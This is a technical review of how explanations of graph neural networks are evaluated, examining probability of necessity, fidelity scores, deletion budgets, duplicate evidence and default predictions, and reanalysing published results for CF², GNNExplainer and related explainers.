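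Like the retraining measure in *GNNX-BENCH*, a GInX score describes a different network from the one that made the original predictions. Suppose most mutagenic molecules in a dataset contain both a nitro group and chlorine, and the original network uses only the nitro group. Once the nitro groups are removed, fine-tuning can lead the network to use chlorine instead. Accuracy would barely fall, and the nitro group would look unimportant even though every original prediction depended on it. The score is still useful for checking a dataset's ground-truth explanations.

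Fine-tuning on an explainer's deletions can also leak the class labels. If the explainer deletes nitrogen–oxygen bonds only from mutagenic molecules, a nitrogen atom with a single bond becomes a reliable sign of mutagenicity, which the fine-tuned network can use to classify molecules. F-Fidelity, a method from 2025, fine-tunes the network on randomly masked inputs before the evaluation. Random masks don't depend on the explainer, so the network can't learn from them to associate a particular kind of deletion with a class. The same fine-tuned network can also be used to evaluate every explainer, which makes the comparison fairer and reduces computation. However, its predictions may depend on different parts of the graph than the original network's predictions do.

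### Filling the gap with a realistic graph

Wu and colleagues keep the original network but change its input. Their method, Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation (DSE), surrounds a subgraph with newly generated edges so that the result resembles the training graphs. The network classifies many of these completed graphs, and the score is a weighted average of its class probabilities.

They justify this with causal inference. In their account, the shift away from the training data is a confounder, a common cause of both the subgraph and the prediction. Because nobody can measure the shift directly, they use the front-door adjustment, a technique from Pearl that works through an intermediate variable:

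$$P(Y \mid do(R)) = \sum_{G^*} P(G^* \mid R) \sum_{R'} P(Y \mid G^*, R')\, P(R')$$

Here do(R) means setting the subgraph to R, and G* is a completed graph. The outer sum covers the possible completions, each weighted by how likely the generator is to produce it from R. The inner sum averages the prediction over the subgraphs R′ that might have led to the same completion, to remove the influence of how the subgraph arose.

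The causal argument is debatable for a trained network. Wu and colleagues include the network's weights in the variable that represents the shift, but those weights are fixed when a researcher tests one network. Giving that network a chosen subgraph is already an intervention, and the network's output depends only on that subgraph. A simpler argument for DSE is that the completed graphs are more realistic, so the network's predictions on them are more relevant to its normal behaviour.

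DSE changed the ranking of explainers. Wu and colleagues ranked six explainers by the precision of their explanations and compared this ranking with the one from each evaluation method. On TR3, the rank correlation rose from 0.011 for ordinary evaluation to 0.943 for DSE, and on graphs made from images of handwritten digits it rose from −0.142 to 0.943. With six explainers, a correlation of 0.943 means the two rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent explainers. On a dataset of film reviews, where 70 volunteers judged the explanations, the correlation rose only from 0.657 to 0.714. The scores of individual explanations still agreed only weakly with their precision. For GNNExplainer on the digits, which Wu and colleagues call the most notable improvement, this correlation rose from −0.11 to 0.17.

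The method depends on a second trained network, the generator, which was far from perfect. On TR3, the generator's completions raised the average score of the correct explanations from 0.438 to 0.603, still well below the 0.958 for whole graphs. The generator adds edges only among nodes already in the explanation. Some of the sentences it completed were ungrammatical.

In all of these experiments, the network received the explanation on its own. For removal, Wu and colleagues give only a formula, which compares the intact graph with completions of the complement. When the generator completes a complement, it may put the deleted evidence back. If a bare nitrogen is attached to a ring carbon, for example, a realistic completion might add two hydrogens, which makes an amino group, or two oxygens, which restores the nitro group. If the generator chose oxygens 40% of the time and the network predicted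 "mutagenic" only for those molecules, the flip rate would be 60%, even if every original prediction depended on the nitro group. Researchers could avoid this by forbidding the generator to restore the deleted part, but they would then have to decide which replacements are different enough.

For molecules, a chemist could instead choose the replacement by hand, such as a single hydrogen in place of the nitro group. This gives a real compound and tests the original network. But the result would apply only to that substitution, and many other kinds of graph have no equally natural replacement.

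### Removal scores in papers from 2026

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* cites Zheng and colleagues' objection and tries to reduce the problem by averaging prediction flips over sampled subgraphs in its necessity score. In the experiments, each sample excludes all of the explanation's nodes and keeps each other node with a probability of 0.5.

This probably makes the graphs less like the training data. A bond outside the explanation is kept only if both its atoms are, which has a probability of 0.25, so a sample loses the whole explanation and, on average, three quarters of the other bonds. Ordinary PN would keep all of those other bonds. Robust fidelity also samples at random, but it deletes only about a tenth of the explanation and nothing else.

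The necessity score is more informative alongside the framework's sufficiency score, which is computed by keeping the explanation and again retaining each other node with a probability of 0.5. Both tests therefore involve the same kind of random damage. If predictions flip on 90% of the samples without the explanation but only 10% of the samples with it, the explanation clearly matters. If they instead flip on 85% of the samples with it, the random damage accounts for nearly all of the necessity score. Both tests use the original network, so adding the second mainly requires more runs.

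*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* also reports a removal score, Fidelity+. Its evaluation keeps every edge and replaces the features of the marked nodes with features shuffled from within the same graph, averaging over ten shuffles. The graph stays intact, but it can still represent an impossible molecule. If the nitrogen of a nitro group received the features of a hydrogen atom, for example, the molecule would contain a hydrogen with three neighbours. The paper acknowledges that such changes can shift the data away from the training distribution, so it uses the scores only to compare explainers under the same procedure, not as direct measures of whether an explanation is correct.

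That restriction is sensible, but using the same procedure for every explainer doesn't by itself make the comparison fair. One explainer may mark a compact group of atoms while another marks the same number scattered across the molecule. Altering the scattered atoms could produce a graph much less like the training data. The second explainer might then have a higher Fidelity+ because of this difference, and averaging over ten shuffles wouldn't correct for it.

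Tai and colleagues leave Fidelity+, the score for removing the explanation, out of their main results, and regard it as especially unreliable for self-explainable networks. Because they define it by class changes, it is the same quantity as PN. They do report the corresponding score for keeping only the explanation, but caution that a poor result may reflect the network's difficulty with altered graphs. Their main measure is agreement with known explanations, which are available for all four of their datasets.

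## Irrelevant edges that go unpenalised and used edges that score zero

PN can mislead even when the network handles every altered graph sensibly. It can give a perfect score to an explanation that marks far more edges than the network used, because deleting the surplus edges does not change the prediction. It can also give zero to an explanation that marks evidence the network did use, because enough other evidence for the same class remains after the deletion.

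### Explanations that mark too much

Azzolin and colleagues illustrate the problem of surplus edges with a line of nodes, u₁ ← u₂ ← … ← uₙ, in which each node sends messages to the node on its left. A one-layer network predicts the class of u₁ using only u₁ and u₂, so only the edge between them can affect the prediction.

Suppose the line has 11 nodes. One explainer marks only the edge between u₁ and u₂, which is exactly right, and another marks all ten edges. Deleting either explanation cuts u₁ off from u₂, so in both cases the network predicts from u₁'s features alone. The two explanations therefore get the same PN, although nine of the edges in the second are irrelevant.

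Their Proposition 2 generalises the example. For an explanation R with ‖R‖ edges, r of them relevant, PN, Fidelity+ and robust Fidelity+ don't depend on ‖R‖ − r, the number of irrelevant edges. For PN, the proof assumes a hard mask and an explanation that already covers every relevant edge. Robust Fidelity+ doesn't penalise irrelevant edges because it deletes each marked edge independently. If the deletion probability is 0.3, the one relevant edge in the line disappears in 30% of samples, whether the explanation has nine other edges or none.

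In the extreme case, an explainer marks every edge of every graph. PS is 100%, because the network receives the intact graph. PN is the share of predictions that change when the graph loses all its edges. If every explained molecule was predicted mutagenic and the network predicts "non-mutagenic" for loose atoms, PN is also 100%, and so is F_NS. The harmonic mean doesn't guard against this, because PN always deletes the whole explanation. Azzolin and colleagues expect larger explanations to be less necessary, but that tendency depends on alterations that leave some of the explanation in place. Rathee and colleagues recommend measuring sparsity, meaning how little of the input an explanation marks, to rule out the whole input as an explanation.

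In graph classification, surplus edges can even raise PN. Every edge of a molecule can affect the prediction, and many networks respond at least slightly to each one. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if a network is injective, meaning it never gives two different inputs the same internal representation, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's class is the entire graph. Their proof concerns changes in the class probabilities, most of which are too small to flip a prediction. But small changes can add up, so removing an explanation made of 20 weakly relevant bonds may flip a prediction that removing the three most important bonds would not.

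The answer key of a standard benchmark can include edges that the model doesn't use. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *DT+GNN*, built a GNN out of decision trees so that a person can read its rules directly. They trained it to recognise the ring nodes in Tree-Cycles, and it learned to check whether a node's neighbours had two neighbours each instead of detecting the ring itself. This rule works because, apart from the root of the tree, only ring nodes have exactly two neighbours. For a typical ring node, the rule involves the two edges that join the node to its neighbours and the two on the far side of those neighbours, but the answer key marks all six edges of the ring. Deleting either set leaves the node equally isolated, so both explanations get the same PN.

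### Deleting a fixed number of edges

To make necessity depend on irrelevant edges, Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting exactly b edges, chosen at random from the explanation, and averaging the change in output over many such choices. If an explanation has n edges and r of them are relevant, the chance of deleting at least one relevant edge is:

$$1 - \binom{n-r}{b} \Big/ \binom{n}{b}$$

The fraction is the share of possible deletions that miss every relevant edge. With b = 1, the correct explanation of the line graph always loses its relevant edge, while the ten-edge explanation loses it 10% of the time. An evaluator who counted flips would therefore give the ten-edge explanation a tenth of the correct explanation's score.

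The number b must not depend on the size of the explanation. Suppose an evaluator deleted 10% of the marked edges. An explanation with one relevant edge among ten would lose one edge, and an explanation with one relevant edge among 100 would lose ten. The chance of deleting the relevant edge would be 10% in both cases, so the 90 extra irrelevant edges would again go unpenalised.

The number of deleted edges, b, should also not depend on the size of the input graph. Azzolin and colleagues consider an explanation with two edges, only one of which is relevant. If b is 10% of the graph's edges, a graph with ten edges gives b = 1 and a 50% chance of deleting the relevant edge. A graph with 20 edges gives b = 2, so the relevant edge is certain to be deleted. The same explanation would look more necessary only because its complement was larger. They therefore set b to a share of the average number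 of edges per graph in the dataset, so that b adapts to the dataset but is the same for every graph in it.

They tested this on GSAT, the self-explainable network discussed earlier, with the artificial dataset Motif2. They compared explanations made from the top 30% of each graph's edges with explanations made from the top 90%:

| Measure | Top 30% of edges | Top 90% of edges |
| --- | --- | --- |
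| Robust Fidelity+ | 18 ± 2 | 21 ± 2 |
| Necessity with a fixed budget | 54 ± 4 | 34 ± 2 |

Tripling the size of the explanation hardly affected robust Fidelity+ but lowered the fixed-budget score by 20 points, far more than the variation across the five training runs.

The size of that fall depends partly on b, which was set to 30% of the average graph's edges. In a graph of average size, the smaller explanation has exactly b edges, so the evaluator deletes all of it, but it deletes only a random third of the larger explanation. The experiment therefore compares removing GSAT's highest-ranked edges with removing random edges from an almost complete graph, and that difference is easy to detect. The two rows also seem to use different scales. At the 90% cutoff, robust Fidelity+ deletes nearly the same share of the explanation, 30%, but gives 21 instead of 34. Azzolin and colleagues measured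 changes in class probabilities, so the effect on a flip rate could be larger or smaller.

Choosing a fixed budget b also involves a trade-off. Deleting only a few edges can't flip predictions that change only after several deletions, but a large b removes small explanations entirely, and the evaluator needs a rule for explanations with fewer than b edges.

A simpler practice is to compare explainers at the same explanation size. *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) keeps the top 25% of edges or features for every method it tests, although it doesn't measure PN. When every explainer can mark only k edges, an irrelevant edge takes up a place that could have gone to a relevant one. In the line graph, suppose the prediction flips when u₁ loses its link to u₂. An explainer that ranks this edge first has a PN of 1 at every k, while one that ranks it fifth has a PN of 0 until k = 5 and 1 from then on.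 The comparison is therefore informative only if it includes small sizes.

Comparing explanations at matched sizes takes only one run of the network per graph and size, and each deletion corresponds to an explanation that a user might see. For explainers that rank edges, PN at several sizes is therefore easier to interpret than an average over random deletions. The fixed budget is more useful for finished explanations of different sizes, such as those from CF-GNNExplainer.

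### Two nitro groups in one molecule

Suppose a network gives each molecule a score of 2 × (number of nitro groups) − 1 and predicts "mutagenic" if the score is positive. It counts a nitro group only if both nitrogen–oxygen bonds are intact. A molecule with two nitro groups scores 3. If the network converts a score s to a probability with the usual formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), this molecule has a 0.95 probability of being mutagenic. The table shows what happens when a researcher deletes different explanations:

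| What the explanation marks | Score after removal | Drop in probability | Flip? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first nitro group | 1 | 0.22 | No |
| The second nitro group | 1 | 0.22 | No |
| Both nitro groups | −1 | 0.68 | Yes |
| One nitrogen–oxygen bond from each group | −1 | 0.68 | Yes |

An explanation that marks one complete nitro group shows exactly the pattern the network detects, and the group contributes 2 points to the score, but its PN is 0. One that marks two unconnected bonds gives a much poorer idea of the pattern, yet has a PN of 1. Fidelity+ reflects the loss of one group here, but only because this network adds up the groups. If the network only checked whether the molecule had at least one nitro group, removing either group would leave the probability unchanged too.

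The example also shows that an edge is irrelevant in the sense of Proposition 2 only if it makes no difference in any combination with other edges. Deleting any single bond leaves the class unchanged, but extending the explanation from one nitro group to both raises PN from 0 to 1.

Duplicate evidence also distorts scores under a fixed budget. Suppose an explanation marks all four nitrogen–oxygen bonds. With b = 2, four of the six possible pairs to delete contain one bond from each group, so the prediction flips 67% of the time. With b = 1, it never flips. The lower score looks like a penalty for irrelevant edges, although the network used all four bonds.

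Philosophers call this situation overdetermination. In the standard example, two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither shot caused the death, because the victim would have died from the other. Only the two shots together meet this definition. Pearl's PN is likewise zero for each shot taken alone.

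One response in legal theory is the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of some sufficient set of conditions. Each bullet passes because it forms a sufficient set by itself. The equivalent test for the molecule is to remove the second nitro group and then check whether the prediction depends on the first. It does, because removing the first group then lowers the score from 1 to −1.

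Another option is to divide the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* describes SubgraphX as an explainer that uses them to evaluate candidate subgraphs. If we add the two nitro groups to the rest of the molecule one at a time, the first changes the class to "mutagenic" and the second changes nothing. Each group comes first in half of the possible orders, so each gets a value of 1/2. Both approaches detect evidence that PN misses, but the number of combinations to consider doubles with every additional part.

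In *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021), Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer objected that removal tests can mislead when a graph contains duplicate evidence. Their example, as described in Chaszczewicz's *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), is a class that depends on whether a graph contains motif A or motif B. If a graph contains both, removing only one leaves the output unchanged, so the test wrongly suggests that the removed motif didn't matter. Faber and colleagues recommended using artificial datasets with known explanations instead.

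A PN of zero correctly indicates that neither motif is necessary. But treating PN as a measure of faithfulness is a mistake, because the low score then suggests that the explanation misdescribes the network. PS can help to avoid this mistake, because one nitro group is enough to preserve the prediction. F_NS loses this information, because it is zero whenever PN is zero, however high PS is.

### Small explanations with zero faithfulness

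Self-explainable networks may be especially prone to this problem, because their training encourages them to select no more evidence than they need. In *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) define a trivial explanation as the smallest subgraph from which the network makes the same prediction. They prove that the training objectives of GSAT and several similar networks reach their minimum exactly when the network selects trivial explanations. The proof assumes that the network always predicts correctly and that it selects or rejects each edge completely.

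They then prove that a trivial explanation can have zero faithfulness. Their example is a classifier that gives a positive answer if a graph has at least one edge. In a triangle, any one of the three edges is a trivial explanation, because it is enough for a positive answer. Deleting it leaves two edges, so the answer doesn't change and the explanation's necessity is zero. Faithfulness, which they define as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, is therefore zero too. An explanation has nonzero necessity only if it marks every edge, both in the triangle and in larger graphs.

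More generally, they show that an explanation has some necessity only if it overlaps every minimal set of evidence that guarantees the prediction. This is why one bond from each nitro group was enough in the earlier example, while one complete group was not. Requiring necessity can therefore produce explanations that grow with the number of duplicates or that collect a fragment of each.

For a self-explainable network, a PN of zero can be more misleading than it is for the two nitro groups. The network's classifier receives only the selected edge. If an evaluator deletes that edge from the triangle, the selecting part of the network can choose another edge and the answer stays positive, so PN is zero even though the deleted edge was the classifier's only evidence. This resembles preemption in philosophy, where one person shoots the victim while another stands ready to shoot if the first doesn't.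 The first shot caused the death, even though the victim would have died anyway.

The theorem doesn't show how often this happens. GSAT's explanations on Motif2 had a fixed-budget score well above zero, and a trained network's selection is rarely all-or-nothing. The effect on PN will depend mostly on how many explained graphs contain more than one copy of the evidence.

### Evidence against the predicted class

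A network can also use edges that count against its prediction. Faber and colleagues included this case, which they called "negative evidence", in their benchmarks. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) repeats it with a one-layer network that predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The network sums its messages, has no constant term, and reaches perfect accuracy.

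Suppose a node has five red neighbours and three blue ones, and the network uses all eight edges to predict "red" by a margin of two. Deleting the blue edges increases the margin to five, so an explanation that marks only those edges has a PN of 0. An explanation that marks three red edges has a PN of 1, because deleting them leaves two red neighbours against three blue. If the explainer adds the three blue edges to this explanation, the deletion leaves two red neighbours and no blue ones. The prediction then stays "red", and PN falls to 0 even though the network used the added edges.

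Explainers can also miss edges that oppose a prediction. In the experiment, GNNExplainer kept the edges that supported the prediction but didn't distinguish opposing edges from irrelevant ones. For problems with two classes, the paper proposes having GNNExplainer explain the class that the network rejected, so that it keeps the opposing edges. An evaluator could check such an explanation by deleting the marked edges and seeing whether the predicted class becomes more probable, but a flip rate can't measure that increase.

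### Molecules with no nitro group

The nitro-counting network gives a molecule with no nitro group a score of −1, so "non-mutagenic" is the default class. Deleting bonds never creates a nitro group, so no deletion can flip this prediction. If half of the test molecules are in this class, as in the earlier example, no explainer can achieve a PN above 50%.

Duplicate evidence can lower the score further. Suppose a test set has 50 molecules with no nitro group, 40 with one and ten with two. An explainer that marks every nitro group has a PN of 50%, while one that marks a single group per molecule has a PN of 40%. A reader who saw only these figures might conclude that both explainers fail at least half the time, although both marked only what the network used.

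Both default predictions and duplicate evidence can produce explanations that are sufficient but not necessary. Deleting every edge helps distinguish the two causes, since it flips the prediction for the molecule with two nitro groups but not for the molecule with none. For this network, the share of graphs whose predictions flip when every edge is deleted is also the highest PN any explainer could reach, so it is useful to report beside PN. PN can exceed this share on some other networks, because deleting some edges can flip a prediction that deleting all of them would restore.

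Trained networks do learn default classes. Müller and colleagues trained their decision-tree network on BA-2Motifs, in which every graph contains either a five-node house or a five-node cycle. The network's final rule predicts "house" if at least five nodes have been recognised as part of a house, and otherwise predicts "cycle" without checking for one. The explanations they extracted from it marked the whole house in one example but only one node of the cycle in another. Deleting the cycle wouldn't create a house, so an explainer that marked the cycle perfectly would probably have a PN of 0 on the cycle graphs. Another network trained on the same data might learn to recognise cycles and treat houses as the default, so one can't tell from the dataset alone which class will have the low scores.

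### What could explain a default prediction

On one view, nothing in the graph explains a prediction of the default class. Many networks add a constant, called a bias term, to the score for each class. Müller and colleagues, following Faber and colleagues, argue that if the bias term decides the class, no part of the input should count as important, so the correct explanation is empty. This explanation is sufficient, because the network predicts the default class without any evidence, but its PN is always 0, because there is nothing to delete.

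Most explainers return an explanation anyway, and it may be arbitrary. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues describe a classifier that gives a positive answer only if every node has an edge, and apply it to a graph of three nodes, only two of which are joined. A person would explain the negative answer by pointing to the isolated node. But any of the three nodes, taken alone, has no edge and also gets a negative answer, so a search for the smallest sufficient subgraph could return any of them.

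The prediction can also depend on an absence. The nitro-counting network predicts "non-mutagenic" because the molecule has no nitro group, and no subgraph can represent that fact. A researcher can test this by adding a nitro group, which raises the score from −1 to 1 and flips the prediction. In BA-2Motifs, adding a single edge across the five-node cycle is enough, because it turns the cycle into a house.

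Several recent counterfactual explainers can make such additions. *ATEX-CF* (2026) both adds and deletes edges to change the predicted class of a node, and *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) also considers changes to node features. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* gives a medical example in which a network uses known drug interactions to predict that drugs A and B are safe together. An explainer limited to the existing graph can only mark the known interactions that influenced this prediction, while one that can add edges might find that the network would predict a raised risk of a hypersensitivity reaction if A also interacted with a third drug, C. If the patient already takes C and nobody has ruled out that interaction, a doctor has a reason to investigate it.

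Choosing which edges to add is difficult. The graphs in BA-2Motifs have 25 nodes and about 25 edges on average. Since 25 nodes form 300 pairs, there are about 275 possible edges to add and more than 37,000 ways to add two. The comparative study includes a baseline that tries every combination of up to two additions and two deletions until the prediction changes. This search doesn't scale to larger graphs, and its results are often implausible.

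*A Completion-Aware Framework* narrows the search. It first deletes some edges from the explanation subgraph, or none if additions alone might be enough. A model trained to predict missing edges then proposes additions that would complete a pattern typical of the target class. Users can include impossible edges, such as chemically invalid bonds, as negative examples in the training to make the model less likely to propose them.

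Adding edges can test a claim about a missing pattern, but it can't repair PN for default predictions, because PN evaluates the edges that an explainer marked and added edges weren't there to mark. If an explainer marks the cycle in a BA-2Motifs graph and an added edge flips the prediction, this doesn't show that the network used the cycle, since attaching a complete house elsewhere would flip it too. Likewise, adding a nitro group flips the prediction for every molecule that had none, so it can't distinguish a good explanation of one of these molecules from a bad one. An explanation of a default prediction would have to name the missing pattern, and evaluators would have to report the success rate of such explanations separately from PN.

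Evaluators can also leave out the problematic cases. In the "infection" benchmark from Faber and colleagues, a node's class is its distance from the nearest infected node, with a class called "5+" for nodes that are further away. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* follows their practice of not explaining nodes in the 5+ class, because these have no correct explanation. It also excludes nodes with more than one shortest path to an infection, which removes the duplicate evidence. On real data, an evaluator can easily separate predictions by class, but can't find the graphs with duplicate evidence without knowing what the network uses as evidence, which the explanation is supposed to reveal.

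## Published scores and the evidence that they track correct explanations

The main evidence that PN and the scores built on it identify good explanations comes from the 2022 experiment in which Tan and colleagues introduced them. On three datasets with known explanations, ranking four explainers by the combined score, F_NS, gave the same order as ranking them by agreement with the known explanations. Ranking by PN alone did not, and later studies have reported very different flip rates for the same explainers on the same datasets.

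### The search behind CF²

One of the four explainers was their own method, CF². For each graph, it looks for the soft masks M* and F* that minimise:

$$\|M^*\|_1 + \|F^*\|_1 + \lambda\left(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha)L_c\right)$$

The first two terms add up the mask values, which penalises large explanations. L_f penalises an explanation that isn't sufficient, and L_c penalises one that isn't necessary. The weight λ, which Tan and colleagues set between 20 and 1,000 depending on the dataset, controls how much these penalties count relative to size. They set α to 0.6, which slightly favours sufficiency. The necessity penalty is:

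$$L_c = \max\left(0,\ 0.5 + P(\hat{y} \mid \text{complement}) - P(\hat{y}_s \mid \text{complement})\right)$$

Here ŷ is the original class and ŷₛ is the most probable of the other classes. If a network still gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.6 and "non-mutagenic" 0.4 after the removal, the penalty is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.7. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, the sum is −0.1, so the penalty is zero. With two classes, the penalty is zero only when the original class's probability is 0.25 or lower, well below the 0.5 at which the prediction flips. L_f works in the opposite direction and is zero when the explanation alone gives the original class a probability of at least 0.75.

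CF² searches for exactly what PN and PS count, so its high scores partly show that the search worked. CF-GNNExplainer also searches for changes that flip the prediction, while GNNExplainer searches for explanations that preserve it. Accordingly, CF-GNNExplainer had a lower PS than GNNExplainer on all six tasks in the experiment and a higher PN on the five where their PN values differed.

### Results from 2022

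The table gives the results for the three datasets with an answer key. The last column is the F₁ score for agreement with that key:

| Dataset | Explainer | Edges marked | PN | PS | F_NS | F₁ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BA-Shapes | GNNExplainer | 6.0 (fixed) | 72.19% | 45.62% | 55.91% | 60.08% |
| BA-Shapes | CF-GNNExplainer | 5.8 | 75.34% | 41.10% | 53.18% | 56.79% |
| BA-Shapes | Gem | 6.0 (fixed) | 61.36% | 52.27% | 56.45% | 64.16% |
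| BA-Shapes | CF² | 6.2 | 76.73% | 68.22% | 72.07% | 66.61% |
| Tree-Cycles | GNNExplainer | 6.0 (fixed) | 100% | 59.72% | 74.78% | 68.06% |
| Tree-Cycles | CF-GNNExplainer | 3.4 | 100% | 31.94% | 48.42% | 59.10% |
| Tree-Cycles | Gem | 6.0 (fixed) | 100% | 29.89% | 46.02% | 57.23% |
| Tree-Cycles | CF² | 5.8 | 100% | 81.94% | 90.08% | 75.69% |
| Mutag₀ | GNNExplainer | 15.0 (fixed) | 71.79% | 97.44% | 82.67% | 68.85% |
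| Mutag₀ | CF-GNNExplainer | 7.7 | 96.26% | 7.48% | 13.88% | 47.39% |
| Mutag₀ | Gem | 15.0 (fixed) | 83.01% | 76.42% | 79.58% | 54.68% |
| Mutag₀ | CF² | 15.0 | 97.44% | 100% | 98.70% | 72.56% |

On Mutag₀, CF-GNNExplainer and CF² have similar probability of necessity (PN) scores, although their explanations are very different. CF² marked 89% of the edges in the known structure and CF-GNNExplainer only 39%, but removing the edges CF-GNNExplainer marked was enough to flip nearly every prediction. Their probability of sufficiency (PS) scores are far apart, at 7.48% for CF-GNNExplainer and 100% for CF². On Tree-Cycles, all four explainers have a PN of 100%, so PN can't distinguish them.

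The fixed sizes make some of these comparisons uneven. GNNExplainer and Gem need the user to choose how many edges to mark. On the two artificial datasets, Tan and colleagues gave both methods the size of the correct shape, but did not give it to CF². On Mutag₀, the fixed size of 15 happens to match the average size of CF²'s explanations. On the CiteSeer citation data, however, GNNExplainer and Gem had to mark five edges, while CF² averaged 3.2.

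The misprint in GNNExplainer's F_NS for CiteSeer features appears to be an isolated error. Of the 23 F_NS values that Tan and colleagues report, 21 agree with the printed PN and PS to within 0.01 points, and the value for CF² on BA-Shapes is about 0.16 points too low. Correcting GNNExplainer's figure reduces the average lead of CF² over its best rival from 13.57% to about 13.1%, and the two methods then score almost the same on CiteSeer features. If the sample was 201 papers, CF² flipped 150 predictions and preserved 191, while GNNExplainer flipped 144 and preserved 200.

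### Which score matched the answer key

Tan and colleagues tested their scores by comparing rankings of four explainers using Kendall's τ, which is the share of explainer pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The rankings by F_NS and F₁ agreed on all six pairs on each dataset, so τ was 1.00. With accuracy in place of F₁, τ was 1.00 on Tree-Cycles and 0.66 on the other two datasets, where one pair was reversed. Accuracy is less useful for this comparison because it also counts every irrelevant edge that an explainer leaves unmarked as correct. On Mutag₀, all four explainers have an accuracy between 96.4% and 97.4%.

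They didn't report the same test for PN, but their figures are enough to calculate it:

| Score compared with F₁ | BA-Shapes | Tree-Cycles | Mutag₀ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F_NS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PS alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PN alone | 0.00 | Undefined (all tied) | 0.00 |

PS alone gives the same rankings as F_NS, so including PN didn't improve the agreement. On BA-Shapes and Mutag₀, PN and F₁ both rank CF² first, but PN reverses F₁'s order for the other three explainers. The experiment therefore doesn't support using PN alone to decide which explainer comes closest to the correct explanations.

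PN may still track precision, the share of marked edges that are correct. Tan and colleagues suggest that the two are connected, and their figures fit this. On both BA-Shapes and Mutag₀, ranking the explainers by PN and by precision gives the same order except for one swapped neighbouring pair. But with only four explainers, two random rankings would agree at least this well one time in six on a given dataset.

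The perfect match for F_NS is less likely to be luck. Four explainers can be ranked in 24 orders, so a random ranking would have a 1 in 24 chance of matching on any one dataset. Multiplying the probabilities for the three datasets would overstate the evidence, because the same explainers appear each time and CF² always comes first. Without CF², the other three can be ranked in six orders, and the chance of matching on all three datasets is 1 in 216. Even this assumes that the datasets are independent, and the match on BA-Shapes depends on a half-point gap between Gem and GNNExplainer.

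Ranking explainers by their average scores is easier than judging single explanations. Kosan and colleagues ran GNNExplainer on the Mutagenicity dataset with different random seeds, selecting ten edges each time. Two runs typically shared only about six edges, yet the probability of sufficiency (PS) hardly changed, so quite different explanations can have similar scores.

Agreement with the known explanation measures plausibility, because people planted the shapes or chose the chemical structure. The networks in these tests were about 98% accurate, so they probably relied on the planted evidence, but the decision-tree network that recognised rings by counting neighbours shows that a network can be accurate for another reason. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* uses separate scores for overlap with the known explanation and for necessity.

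Tan and colleagues expect F_NS to rank explainers just as well on datasets without ground-truth explanations. On NCI1 and CiteSeer, the two such datasets in their study, the networks were only 69% and 71% accurate. A validation on networks that are nearly always right may not carry over to networks that are wrong on about 30% of their inputs. The code for the experiment includes the trained networks, so other researchers could at least extend the validation to more than four explainers and check the share of explanations that pass both tests.

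### The same explainers with different scores

Later flip rates are often far from those of 2022. The table compares Tan and colleagues' figures with those of Kosan and colleagues from 2023 and of *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* from September 2026. The average number of deleted edges is in brackets:

| Dataset and explainer | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
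| Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer | 100% (3.4) | 50% (1.0) | 38.7% (1.0) |
| Tree-Cycles, CF² | 100% (5.8) | 24% (4.6) | 35.2% (4.7) |
| BA-Shapes, CF-GNNExplainer | 75.3% (5.8) | 63% (1.4) | 100% (1.1) |
| BA-Shapes, CF² | 76.7% (6.2) | 75% (4.2) | 68.6% (22.9) |

Much of the disagreement on Tree-Cycles probably comes from researchers explaining different nodes. The 2026 percentages correspond to 34 and 31 flips among the 88 test nodes. The dataset has 871 nodes, which matches a complete binary tree of 511 nodes with 60 six-node rings attached. The usual description mentions 80 rings, but that would leave 391 tree nodes, which don't form a complete tree. If there are 60 rings, about 41% of the nodes belong to them, or roughly 36 of the 88. Deleting edges can break a ring but can't create one, so predictions for tree nodes would rarely flip, and CF-GNNExplainer's 34 flips would be nearly all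 that were possible.

The same calculation fits the 2022 figures. A fifth of the dataset is 174 nodes, and 41% of those is 72, the sample size that matches most of Tan and colleagues' results. They seem to have explained only the ring nodes. A PN of 39% in a study that counted the tree nodes could therefore describe explanations almost as successful as a PN of 100% in a study that left them out.

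CF² did much worse than CF-GNNExplainer in Kosan and colleagues' 2023 comparison. They had set α to 0, which removes the sufficiency penalty, and expected this to produce more flips. They attribute the result to the size penalty, which dominated the search. Tan and colleagues had already found that CF² gives better explanations with any α between 0 and 1 than with α set to 0 or 1.

Published results for graph classification also disagree. On Proteins, a dataset of enzymes and non-enzymes, Kosan and colleagues found that CF² never flipped a prediction. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) reports a flip rate of 75.9% for CF² on the same dataset, but there CF² deleted nearly half of each graph's edges.

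The score also depends on the network being explained. When Bechtoldt and Bender changed only the network, CF² flipped 82.0% of predictions on Mutagenicity by the type of network used in the CF² paper, but only 62.2% by the network Bechtoldt and Bender used for every explainer. CF² deleted about 60% of the edges in both cases, so explanation size didn't cause the 20-point difference. Kosan and colleagues tested RCExplainer on AIDS, a dataset of molecules labelled by activity against HIV, and it flipped 9% of a GCN's predictions and 90% of an attention-based network's.

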